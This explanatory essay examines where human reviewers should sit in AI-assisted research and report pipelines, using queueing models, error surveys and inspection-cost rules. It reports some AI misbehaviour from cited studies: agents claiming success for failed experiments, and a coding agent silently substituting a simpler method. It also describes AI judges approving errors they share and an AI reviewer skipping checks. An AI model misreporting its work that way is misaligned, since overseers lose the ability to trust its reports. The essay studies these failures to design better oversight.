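# Where humans should sit in human-AI knowledge production: choosing which steps from source material to published text stay with a person

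## The steps from source material to published text, and two ways human review fails

In human-AI knowledge production, people and AI systems together produce reports, research papers, reference articles and similar texts. An AI system can now search for sources, extract facts from them, analyse the facts and write a draft, which a person or an organisation then publishes under its own name. Before such systems existed, authors did a good deal of checking without setting out to, because it is hard to write a page about a study without reading some of it. When software writes the page, that unplanned checking no longer happens, and someone has to decide which steps a person will still take.

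The ordered steps from question and source material to published and corrected text make up the pipeline. Take a research organisation that wants to publish a cited report on whether phone bans in schools improve exam results. Its pipeline looks something like this:

1. Setting the question. Does "improve" mean the average mark or the marks of the weakest pupils, and in which countries?
2. Choosing sources. A search turns up several hundred studies, news stories and ministry papers, and most of them have to go.
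3. Extracting facts: how many schools each study covered, how much the marks changed, over what period.
4. Drawing inferences. Some studies found a rise and others found nothing, and the report has to make something of the whole set.
5. Drafting the text.
6. Checking the draft against the sources, data and calculations behind it.
7. Sign-off, the act by which a named person accepts responsibility for publication.
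8. Correction after publication, when a reader points out that one of the studies covered only primary schools.

In practice, people return to earlier steps, for example to find more sources when the draft has a gap, but the list is good enough to locate a mistake. A claim is one statement in the text that can be true or false by itself, such as "marks rose in the schools with a ban". Grounding is the match between a claim and the source, data or calculation given for it. A conclusion is an inference or recommendation drawn from the text's claims taken together, such as that ministers should bring in a ban. A key claim is one on which a conclusion depends. An escaped error is one still in the text when it is published.

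### Four jobs inside "human in the loop"

Organisations that use AI for this kind of work usually promise to keep a "human in the loop". The phrase covers four different jobs. Deciding means making the choices that the evidence doesn't settle, such as which question to ask, how to interpret an ambiguous finding, and whether to publish. Writing means producing the words. Checking means comparing claims with what supports them and looking for mistakes. Answering for the result means taking responsibility for the published text when someone complains.

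A person can hold any of these jobs without the others. The director who signs the phone report without opening any of the studies is accountable for it but hasn't checked it. A fact-checker may open every study and still have no power to stop publication. Both are called humans in the loop, so readers learn very little from that phrase about what either person did.

Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe four jobs that companies give the human reviewer: checking and approving output, deciding ambiguous cases, giving feedback that improves the tools, and supplying ethical judgement. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, instead propose a framework that divides up the work of checking AI-produced research. A human sets the question, the claims and the conditions for accepting a result. The AI derives results and drafts reports,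 specialised software runs the checks, and an auditor, which may be another AI, examines whether each check addressed the claim as the author stated it. Every decision that changes what the text claims stays with the human. The work can be divided in other ways, but any pipeline needs some division because the four jobs take very different amounts of time, and the first way human review fails involves time.

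### From bottleneck to rubber stamp

A review step becomes a bottleneck when work arrives faster than the reviewer can examine it. Suppose one reviewer works eight hours a day and needs an hour per report. If 20 reports arrive each day, the reviewer finishes eight and the backlog grows by 12. After a five-day week, 60 reports are waiting, which is seven and a half days of work.

The reviewer can clear the backlog by spending 24 minutes on each report, which fits 20 reports into 480 minutes. Suppose each report makes 40 claims that cite a source, and opening the source and finding the passage takes three minutes per claim. The reviewer can check 20 claims in an hour but only eight in 24 minutes. If the errors are spread evenly across the claims and the reviewer spots every error in the claims checked, the catch rate (the share of errors that a reviewer finds) drops from 50% to 20%. If 80 reports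 arrive instead, each gets six minutes, enough to check two claims, and the catch rate falls to 5%.

At that point the step is close to a rubber stamp, a review that approves nearly everything without a check that could find errors. A high approval rate alone does not show that a review is a rubber stamp, since a careful reviewer of excellent reports would also approve nearly all of them.

Review tends to slide in this direction because authors and managers can see the queue and complain about the wait. Nobody notices a missed error until a reader finds it, so complaints about errors come months later or not at all.

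Delay also sets in before arrivals exceed capacity, because work arrives in clumps. Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, model an academic journal with a standard result from queueing theory. If a journal can handle μ manuscripts per day and λ arrive per day on average, at random times, the expected time from arrival to decision is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

If a reviewer can clear eight items a day and six arrive, the expected time from arrival to decision is half a day. It rises to one day with seven arrivals, two days with 7.5 and ten days with 7.9. Bhargava and colleagues call this steep rise the capacity cliff. An office that plans to keep its reviewer busy 99% of the time can therefore expect a long queue.

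Bhargava and colleagues also model the effect of shorter reviews. They assume that the error in an editor's estimate of a paper's quality shrinks as reviewers spend longer, with each further minute helping less than the one before. On that assumption, cutting a review from 60 minutes to 24 multiplies the variance of the error by 2.5 at most, and perhaps by much less, so a quick review keeps a fair part of its value. They acknowledge that the true curve may be S-shaped, with little gained in the first few minutes, but assume that journals operate above that stretch. Checking a claim against its source does seem to follow an S-shaped curve, because the time spent is of no use until the reviewer has the passage open. A reviewer who divides 24 minutes evenly over 40 claims has 36 seconds for each and may end up checking none of them. Picking eight claims and skipping the rest would at least get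 those eight checked.

### The load in 2026

Tate and Yang estimate that generating a plausible 50-page report takes 15 to 30 minutes, so one person with an AI tool could produce 16 to 32 in a working day, and one reviewer could realistically face twenty. The reviewer then needs hours for each. Tate and Yang say that the person who created a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that those shares have now swapped. Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go". Experts burn out and leave, and the junior colleagues who may replace them are more willing to trust the output and sign quickly. This evidence comes from an industry panel and conversations with companies, so the percentages are impressions rather than measurements.

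A larger study supports the direction of the change, though not its size. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) draws on interviews at more than 20 companies, most of them large and long established. Armstrong and Shah found workers moving from doing tasks to supervising software that does them. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, for example, has tried using AI to draft applications for drug approval. The person in charge of the documents still has to know what a good application looks like, because a novice could not tell whether to believe the draft. This limits how much hiring more reviewers can relieve a bottleneck. Armstrong and Shah mostly interviewed managers, who may not know how carefully reviewers read.

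Submissions to the journal *Management Science* rose 22%, from 4,710 in 2024 to 5,735 in 2025, and Bhargava and colleagues report growth of roughly 50% between 2022 and 2025 at two major journals. They attribute the strain to AI-assisted authorship. The counts alone don't show how much of the growth is due to AI, but reviewers have more papers to review whatever the cause. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), a commentary in *Science*, describes the effect on publishers, for whom rigorous human checking of AI-generated papers is making publication slower and more expensive.

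On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three, leaving 719, and 14 others had needed repairs. They consider this rate normal for research at the frontier. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said of one proof, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". A review backlog therefore delays work that people want. At one working week per manuscript, a single referee would need about 15 years. Referees could share the load, but Eigner and colleagues judge that the release exceeds what human referees can read in any reasonable time.

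About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. Nobody has to referee the steps of those proofs, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that no one had yet done this for the collection. Checking the statement is a far smaller job than refereeing the proof. For example, the paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function is 199 pages long, and its formal statement is nine lines.

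The unformalized results still needed readers. OpenAI warned in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", a line repeated in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the mathematician Melissa Lee on a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. OpenAI published the results together with a procedure for revising them, which it explained in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Some of the work that referees normally do before publication therefore moved to correction, the last step of the pipeline.

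### Why checking has not become as cheap as writing

The AI side of this work costs very little. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) puts the computing cost of finding ten new results at roughly $2,000 in total, though people then worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts. Leech and colleagues very loosely estimate $100 to $1,000 per result for the October release.

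*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) explains that AI removes much of the effort of writing a paper but leaves most of the effort of checking it. Producing a plausible paper used to take expertise and a lot of time. This acted as a crude filter, since few people would go to that trouble for nothing, and peer review developed with the filter in place. To verify a paper, a reader has to identify its central claims, find the evidence for each, work out the author's unstated assumptions, and judge whether the evidence supports the claims. Prose makes this harder than it needs to be, because the author knew, or should have known, which facts supported which conclusions, but the reader has to reconstruct those connections from the text.

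Every reader who wants to verify the text has to repeat the checking. With 40 claims at three minutes each, checking the phone report takes two hours. If 500 readers each checked it, they would spend 1,000 hours on a text that took half an hour to generate. Hardly any of them will, because they believe that whoever signed it has already done so. A rubber stamp therefore does more damage than its place near the end of the pipeline suggests.

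Published research often lacks material that would make it easier for readers to check. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. They found released code for 83% of the systems, but found the random seeds or execution records that someone else would need to reproduce a run for only 38%.

Ma doubts that better AI could close the gap by doing the checking as well. A better generator lets one person produce many more texts, while a better verifier still has to check them one at a time, and paper mills will keep using whatever is cheapest. Ma also cites tests in which automated checkers missed many significant errors in manuscripts, but tests of AI ability date quickly, so that part of the argument may not last. The best counterexample is the Lean proofs, where software does nearly all the checking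 at a cost no referee could match. This works because a mathematical claim, once stated formally, leaves nothing open to interpretation. It would not work for a claim such as "phone bans improve exam results", which can't be stated that way.

Some of the repeated work of review also benefits the people who do it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who came to understand the ideas in the October papers could do all sorts of new things with them. They would gain that understanding by working through the proofs, much as a referee does, so a pipeline that removes all the human reading also removes this way of learning the ideas.

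### Three designs

An organisation with more drafts than reviewing hours can arrange its people in three ways. The first is to have a person check every claim in every text before publication. This offers the most protection while there are enough reviewing hours, but it holds up publication once they run out.

One option is to let the pipeline run by itself and have a person accept or reject the finished text. This takes little human effort and puts a person's name on the document. It is also the arrangement in which the person is most likely to approve without really checking, because they see the sources, extracted facts and inferences all at once, as fluent prose, with little time and a strong expectation of saying yes.

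A workflow can instead stop at a few fixed decision points until a person decides something, with automated checks moving the text along between them. Eigner and colleagues use four. Before the run, the human states the claims and what would count as establishing them. After the software has run its checks, the human reviews how it interpreted any ambiguous claim. After the audit, the human rules on each mismatch between a claim and its check, and finally confirms doubtful entries in the record of who contributed what. They have tried the mathematical version on an example with two claims, a much smaller scale than 719 manuscripts. Unlike reviewing everything, this design can let an error that arises between two decision points reach the reader without any person having looked at it.

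## Finding the steps where errors enter

Before choosing where people should stop the work and decide, a designer has to know where errors arise. This differs even between pipelines that do the same job. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, used an AI judge to look for errors in 100 runs of each of two systems that search the web and write reports. With Open Deep Research, the report drifted from the user's instructions in 51 runs and contained statements that its sources did not support in 25. With Step Deep Research, the report drifted in only seven runs but contained unsupported statements in 80. An editor using Open Deep Research should therefore mainly check the report against the user's instructions, while an editor using Step Deep Research should mainly check it against the sources. An organisation has to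 survey its own pipeline because error rates from other pipelines may not apply to it.

### Running an error survey

The survey starts from finished texts, because only errors that survive to the end reach readers. Someone lists every claim in, say, the last 20 reports and draws 200 at random. The draw is random because wrong texts often look fine, so checking only the claims that look doubtful would miss errors. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), a test of AI scientists in simulated laboratories, compares the outcomes of 126 runs with the known truth. Of the 83 runs that did not produce a correct report, 69 produced one that was plausible but wrong, and 14 produced an incomplete report or none at all.

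The surveyor then traces each wrong claim back through the steps. Suppose marks rose by 1.4% in the study, but the phone report gives 14%. If the table of extracted facts also has 14%, the mistake arose at extraction, and if it has 1.4%, the mistake arose in drafting. The surveyor records the earliest step at which the claim was wrong, because only a person placed after that step could have caught the error.

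This only works if the pipeline keeps its intermediate files. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote 936 studies and recorded the output file that each of the 1.92 million numbers in them came from. With such a record, a surveyor can trace a number in the text directly to the calculation that produced it.

The files also have to be raw output, not an AI system's summary of it. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had AI agents try to turn four machine-learning ideas into papers, and three of the attempts failed. The agents repeatedly reported success when the experiments had plainly failed. Trehan and Chopra traced this to the evaluation step, where an agent read the reports written during the experiments instead of the logs. In one attempt, training ran too slowly, so the coding agent swapped the planned method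 for a simpler one. A text based on that run could report every number correctly and still misstate what the experiment tested.

Four attempts can't show how common such failures are, and the models date from 2025. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer system that beat the best human result on 86 of 107 research problems. Their audit reran the code behind the system's papers and compared it line by line with the written methods, and both the numbers and the methods matched. An organisation with a system like this may find hardly any such errors, and can then assign its people to other steps.

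### Five kinds of error

The surveyor also records what kind of error each one is, since a check that finds one kind can be useless against another.

- An invented source. The phone report cites a ministry evaluation that does not exist. Software can now nearly eliminate this kind: Nam and colleagues found no invented references among 1,814.
- A real source that does not support the claim. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tested six research systems on 100 questions that they had picked for being error-prone. Depending on the system, 7% to 21% of claims cited the wrong document although the system had retrieved another that did support them. A further 10% to 15% had no support in anything the system had retrieved.
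- A wrong extraction or calculation. Kosmos, an AI system that analyses data, reads papers and writes up its findings, reported a very strong correlation between two measurements in mouse brains. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, quote an expert who redid the analysis and concluded that the system had mixed up the values of some of the mice. The real correlation was weak and not statistically significant.
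- An unsupported inference. Kosmos also proposed that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly a cell's p53 defence system responds to radiation. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, checked this in the data from four cell lines. The correlation was weakly negative, and 76% of randomly chosen sets of five genes gave one at least as strong.
- An omission. The phone report leaves out the largest study, which found no effect. Facts can also go missing halfway through. In an example from *IterSynth* (2026), a research system retrieved two correct facts, but its summary dropped the relationship between them, and a later step drew the wrong conclusion.

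### Accuracy by kind of statement

In an evaluation published in November 2025, Mitchener and colleagues came close to an error survey by measuring the accuracy of Kosmos separately for three kinds of statement. They took 102 statements from three representative reports and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The experts checked statements based on data by reanalysing the dataset, and statements based on the literature by searching for papers. They did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had used as support, so they could not repeat its mistakes simply by following its work. Other surveys would benefit from the same precaution.

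For synthesis statements, which interpret results, the expert assumed the reported results were correct and judged only whether the interpretation followed from them. The synthesis figure therefore measures only the inference step and does not count errors in the underlying results.

Mitchener and colleagues give percentages, and only one set of counts fits them and adds up to 102:

| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Accuracy | 95% interval |
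|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |

If p is the share of accurate statements in a random sample of n, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For synthesis that is √(0.579 × 0.421/19) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends roughly twice that far on each side of the estimate. (The table uses Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples.) Kosmos may get its interpretations right anywhere from little more than a third to about three-quarters of the time. This range is probably too narrow, because the statements came from only three reports and those from the same report can share a mistake. The 28-point gap between data analysis and synthesis is probably real, but its 95% interval runs from about 3 to 52 points. Measuring synthesis accuracy to within ten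 points would take about 90 statements.

Synthesis and data analysis each account for eight of the 21 errors. A reviewer could find the synthesis errors by judging 19 statements, but would have to check 55 to find the data analysis errors.

Kosmos's maker, Edison Scientific, has since rebuilt it around an agent that writes code, so these figures describe an older version. Other systems' conclusions were also weak in a newer test, SciConBench, which compares AI-written scientific conclusions with expert-written ones on about 9,200 questions. The best agent in its preprint scored 0.337 out of 1. The score is a factual F1, which combines the share of an agent's statements that are right with the share of the expert's points that it covers. Because omissions also lower this score, it can't be compared with the 57.9%.

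An AI may also reach a correct conclusion without relying on the evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested AI agents on data with the evidence for an answer kept, removed or reversed. Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy, but 41% when the answer also had to follow the evidence. They often stuck to the original answer, presumably because they knew it from training. In a survey of published claims, such answers would count as correct, but the same system could get a new finding wrong if it contradicts what the system learned.

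### Tracing errors to single agents

Many research systems consist of several AI agents that pass text to one another. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced errors to individual agents in three open-source systems. In all three, searcher agents find and condense web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator directs the others and assembles the report.

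Hirsch and colleagues test each agent against its own inputs. An agent passes if what it wrote follows from what it received, even if what it received was false. This is also easier than comparing every sentence with hundreds of full documents. For one sentence, the test goes as follows:

1. An AI judge searches the agent's inputs for passages that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the agent made something up, which is called a hallucination.
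2. The judge discards the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. If the sentence itself carries no citation, the agent left it out.
4. The judge keeps only the passages whose sources the sentence cites. If these don't support it on their own, the agent dropped a citation that it needed.

To find where an error in the final report began, Hirsch and colleagues first test the orchestrator's sentence. If it fails, they assign the error to the orchestrator. If it passes, they test the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and keep working backward until an agent fails or they reach an original web page.

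In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began at the orchestrator, compared with 52.6% for MS-Agent and 100% for TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's researcher agents made errors more often than its orchestrator did, in 71% of their sampled sentences compared with 31%. But much of what the researcher agents write never reaches the report, which the orchestrator writes itself.

The tracing rule also inflates the orchestrator's share. If a researcher agent leaves out a citation and the orchestrator uses the uncited note, the rule attributes the error to the orchestrator, although the researcher made it first. This problem doesn't affect hallucinations traced to the orchestrator, because there the orchestrator added something that was not in its inputs. About 73 of AI-Q's final-report errors were hallucinations, and roughly 60 of them began at the orchestrator, which is close to its share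 of all errors. A person checking AI-Q's work would therefore do more good after the orchestrator than among the researchers' notes, even though those notes are also poor. These shares are approximate, because the AI judge agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

Some of these errors can be prevented without a person checking for them. Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations, and the share of claims whose citations supported them rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so part of the gain may be chance, but adding one sentence to a prompt takes almost no effort. The orchestrator's share of the errors then fell to 77% and the researcher agents' share rose from 15% to 23%, so a survey of where errors enter goes out of date when the pipeline changes.

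### What a survey misses

A survey of claims doesn't check whether the report answers the right question. If the ministry wanted to know about the weakest pupils and the report covers average marks, every claim in it can still pass. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) classifies 10.55% of the failures it catalogues as misunderstood requirements. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their evaluation, which can't show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most worth doing. The surveyor can find such errors only by showing the report to whoever asked the question.

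Biased choices of sources also go undetected, because every sentence about the chosen studies can be accurate even when the omitted ones contradict them. Zhan and colleagues found that the systems they tested drew mostly on what they had retrieved early, even when later results were more relevant. Among highly relevant groups of passages, the systems ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, so a finding from a single study is more likely to be left out than one that ten web pages repeat. *IterSynth* describes a related failure, in which a wrong claim entered a system's memory and the system then tended to search for evidence that confirmed it.

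A second random sample, drawn from the retrieved documents rather than from the text, helps find omissions. For each document, the surveyor asks whether the report should have used it. A sample of published claims can't contain omissions, and AI reviewers find them hard to spot. The second sample still misses documents that the search never found, so a subject expert should run a few searches independently.

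Auditors can also share the system's errors. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge reports from a system that also ran on GPT-5, and Hirsch and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to judge MS-Agent, whose agents ran on GPT-5 models. A model that has learned a false statement may both write it and approve it. In the experiment with altered evidence, AI judges kept rewarding answers that the data no longer supported. Human experts offer some protection, but they can also believe a wrong figure that everyone in their field repeats.

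### From a tally to a place for the editor

Suppose the organisation behind the phone report samples 200 claims, ten from each of 20 reports. Thirty are inferences and 170 state single facts. The surveyor finds 25 errors:

| Kind of error | Earliest faulty step | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Choosing sources | 0 |
| Source does not support the claim | Drafting | 8 |
| Wrong extraction or calculation | Extracting facts | 5 |
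| Unsupported inference | Drawing inferences | 12 |

A typical 40-claim report has six inferences, of which 2.4 are wrong, and 34 factual claims, of which 2.6 are wrong. The editor has an hour per report, and she needs five minutes to judge an inference and three to check a factual claim. Until now she has picked claims at random from the finished draft. She gets through about 18, which include an average of 2.3 of the five errors.

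After the survey, she spends half of her hour checking all six inferences before the system drafts any text from them. On average, 2.4 of them are wrong. She spends the other half hour checking ten factual claims in the finished draft, which contain another 0.8 errors. If she recognises every error she sees, she now catches 3.2 in the hour instead of 2.3. The survey's sample was small, with 12 of 30 inferences wrong, and the true rate could be as low as 25%. Even at that rate, she would catch 2.3 errors, compared with 1.9 under the old arrangement.

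The eight citation errors arose when the system rewrote paragraphs and left the citations attached to the wrong sentences. The organisation should try to fix that problem in the software before assigning it to the editor. If the fix works, most of the remaining factual errors will come from extraction, and she can spend her second half hour on the table of extracted facts.

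## How much checking is worth its cost

An error survey can show an editor where to look, but not how long to keep looking. Another hour of checking would nearly always turn up another error, but eventually the errors she finds are worth less than the hour. To judge when to stop, she has to measure a missed error in the same unit as her own work. She might count a wrong figure behind the phone report's main conclusion as 600 minutes, if someone would need ten hours to find out how it got in, correct the page and write to everyone who used it.

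### The expected-loss rule

Checking an item is worthwhile when

error probability × catch rate × cost of an escaped error > cost of the check

The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average. Suppose that 5% of claims are wrong, that a check takes four minutes, and that the editor recognises 80% of the errors in the claims she checks. If an escaped error in a key claim wastes 600 minutes, the check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 600 = 24 minutes, six times as long as it takes. If an escaped error in a minor claim wastes 20 minutes, the same check prevents an average loss of only 0.8 minutes, so she should check only the key claim.

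Dividing the time the check takes by the other two factors gives the break-even error rate, which is 0.83% for the key claim and 25% for the minor one. An editor who knows only that her error rate is between 1% and 25% should therefore check the key claim and skip the minor one. The rule ignores the time needed to correct the errors she finds, but this matters little when a correction takes minutes and a missed error wastes hours.

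### Inspecting all or none

Manufacturers have long had the same problem with parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule from *Out of the Crisis*, by the quality expert W. Edwards Deming. Let p be the share of parts that are defective, k₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and k₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part. Inspecting nothing is cheapest if p is below k₁/k₂, and inspecting every part is cheapest if p is above it.

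In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a television that contained a bad one, so testing every circuit would break even if 1% were bad. Only 0.015% were bad, but the company tested them all and wasted nearly $18 for every 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later, so checking every transaction would break even if 0.05% had mistakes. The actual rate was 0.1%, so it was cheapest to check them all, although 999 in 1,000 were correct.

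Inspecting half the parts is never better than both inspecting all of them and inspecting none. Each inspection costs the same and prevents the same average loss, so if one part is worth inspecting, they all are. Deming therefore rejected acceptance sampling, in which a factory judges a whole shipment by a sample. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), he denounced it in 1986 as a waste of money.

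Researchers in the 1960s extended the result to production lines. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* proves that, under certain conditions, the cheapest plan inspects either the whole batch or nothing at each stage. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* also considers where to place the inspection points and again finds that the cheapest plan is all or nothing at each stage. A line with five stages therefore has only 32 plans to compare. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* allows for inspectors who miss defects. In that case, the best policy at a stage is usually still to inspect in one range of conditions and not in the other, but there are exceptions.

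An editor can use the same calculation to decide where to check. In the phone-report survey, a typical report had 34 factual claims, with an average of one wrong extraction and 1.6 misplaced citations. Suppose that checking a claim takes three minutes in either the table of extracted facts or the draft, that the editor catches every error present when she checks, and that each error left in the published report loses the organisation 200 minutes. Correcting a wrong figure takes one minute in the table but 20 in the draft, where a whole paragraph depends on it. Moving a citation takes one minute. If she checks only the draft, the total is 124 minutes, including corrections and time lost to missed errors. If she checks only the table, the total is 423, because the citation errors arise later. Checking both brings it to 207. If the organisation fixes the citation problem in software, checking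 only the table takes less time than checking only the draft, at 103 minutes against 122.

The factory results only partly apply to text. Deming's rule assumes a final test, such as the one a television with a bad circuit fails before it leaves the factory. A report with a wrong figure reads just as well as one without, so the error reaches readers, and k₂ has to represent the full cost of a published error. Claims also vary far more than circuits do. The all-or-none result holds only for items with the same error rate and the same cost of error, so an editor should apply it separately to each group of similar claims, perhaps checking every key claim and no minor ones.

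Deming's rule also requires a stable error rate. SPC for Excel warns that a company that stops inspecting must still test enough parts to know that the supplier's process has not changed. An AI pipeline can change suddenly when the provider updates the model. Errors in text also come in clusters, for example when a fault shifts every citation in a chapter. If a checker finds one such error, there are more likely to be others, so it can be worthwhile to check a sample first, and the rest only if the sample contains errors.

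### The best time to stop

Someone reading a draft can stop at any moment, whereas an inspector either tests a circuit or doesn't. The reader usually finds more errors in the first few minutes than in the last few. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses search theory, which dates from US Navy research in the 1940s, to work out the best moment to stop.

A draft contains an error with probability q, and the reviewer checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average. The search has no memory, so ten minutes of looking in vain make the next minute neither more nor less likely to succeed. The chance of finding the error within V minutes is then

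s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Repairing a found error takes R minutes, and an escaped one costs c minutes. The reviewer wants to minimise the expected total:

V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

The first minute finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, and each error found saves c − R minutes. That minute is worth spending only if q(c − R)/κ is more than one, so checking pays only when the error rate is above

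q† = κ / (c − R)

Each further minute is worth less than the one before, because the reviewer may already have found the error. She should stop when another minute of checking would save exactly one minute, which happens at

V* = κ ln(q / q†)

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes. The expected total is then 18 minutes per draft, compared with 60 if nobody checks. With other error rates the formula gives:

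| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an error after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

### Why better AI saves time but not errors

The share of drafts with an escaped error stays at 0.85% while the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 1%. The reviewer stops checking when the remaining risk is too small to justify another minute. That level of risk depends on κ, R and c, not on the draft's initial quality, so a better AI only lets her reach it sooner. Escaped errors become rarer only when the AI's error rate falls below q†, where she no longer checks drafts at all.

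This is the optimal behaviour, but people may not behave this way. A reviewer who kept spending 12 minutes per draft after the error rate had fallen from 10% to 1% would cut escapes to about 0.08%, but she would spend an extra 11.5 minutes per draft to prevent losses averaging about 4.5 minutes. An organisation that wants fewer escaped errors than the optimum allows has probably set c too low.

Making errors easier to find saves checking time and lets fewer of them escape. If links that open at the exact passage halve κ to 2.5 minutes, q† falls to 0.42%. With a 10% error rate, the best checking time drops from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and half as many errors escape. For very good drafts, with an error rate of 1%, the best checking time instead rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because each minute of checking now catches more errors.

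A system can also help by indicating which of its outputs are doubtful. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four AI models on six document tasks typical of financial firms. Without confidence scores, a reviewer had no basis for skipping anything and had to check all of the output. When the system had to cite a passage and state its confidence for each item, the reviewer could skip the confident ones and check 49%. Ahuja chose the confidence cut-off using half the cases and tested it on the other half. In that test, the errors left after review stayed within a limit of 1% of items in 17 of 20 setups.

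The systems had not become more accurate. They got 94.8% of items right, compared with 96.2% for the plain version. In the factory's all-or-none terms, the confidence scores split one pile of items into two with different error rates. But on summaries of real company filings, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

### When the reviewer overrates the AI

So far we have assumed that the reviewer knows the true error rate. If she underestimates it by a factor of m, she checks less, and Lijo shows that this loses an average of κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, as long as she still checks a little. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error and she believes that 1% do. She spends less than a minute on each draft instead of 12, and 8.5% of drafts still contain an error after her check, instead of 0.85%. She saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra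 errors leave the organisation with a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would lose only 7 minutes per draft, so a reviewer who has to guess should guess high.

Lijo tested this on AI reviewers. In each trial, an AI drafted a one-page brief with nine figures from three companies' filings, all published after the models' training data were collected. Lijo planted an error in a set share of the drafts. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a filing at a time. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes and a missed error counted as 600, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

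When the prompt included the true error rate, the reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. The reviewer checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews at 2%, every line in 54% of reviews at 5%, and every line in all reviews at 10% and above. The reviewer rarely checked only some of the lines, although a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors. At a 5% error rate, the total would have been about 23 minutes with one lookup, 27 with a full check and 30 with no check.

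Lijo then set the true error rate at 30% and told the reviewer it was 3%. In 29 of 40 reviews, the reviewer didn't look anything up, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When it was given the true rate, it never skipped checking and no errors got through. Giving the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

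All 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, and all 16 missed errors came from reviews that never opened such a line. The reviewer was told the error rate was 3%, and at that rate and the prices in its prompt, skipping the check was better than checking everything. That rate was wrong, so the experiment is a strong argument for measuring error rates before telling reviewers about them. It is much weaker evidence about people, who don't usually have the costs written out for them, and it covers only one reviewer model.

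A person may know the true error rate and still check too little, because she bears only part of the loss when an error escapes. If only 60 of the 600 minutes lost fall on her, her own threshold for checking is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, and she gains nothing by checking drafts at that error rate. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this gap between what workers and their employers lose. In its model, a worker can do a job by hand, give it to an AI without checking the result, or give it to an AI and check.

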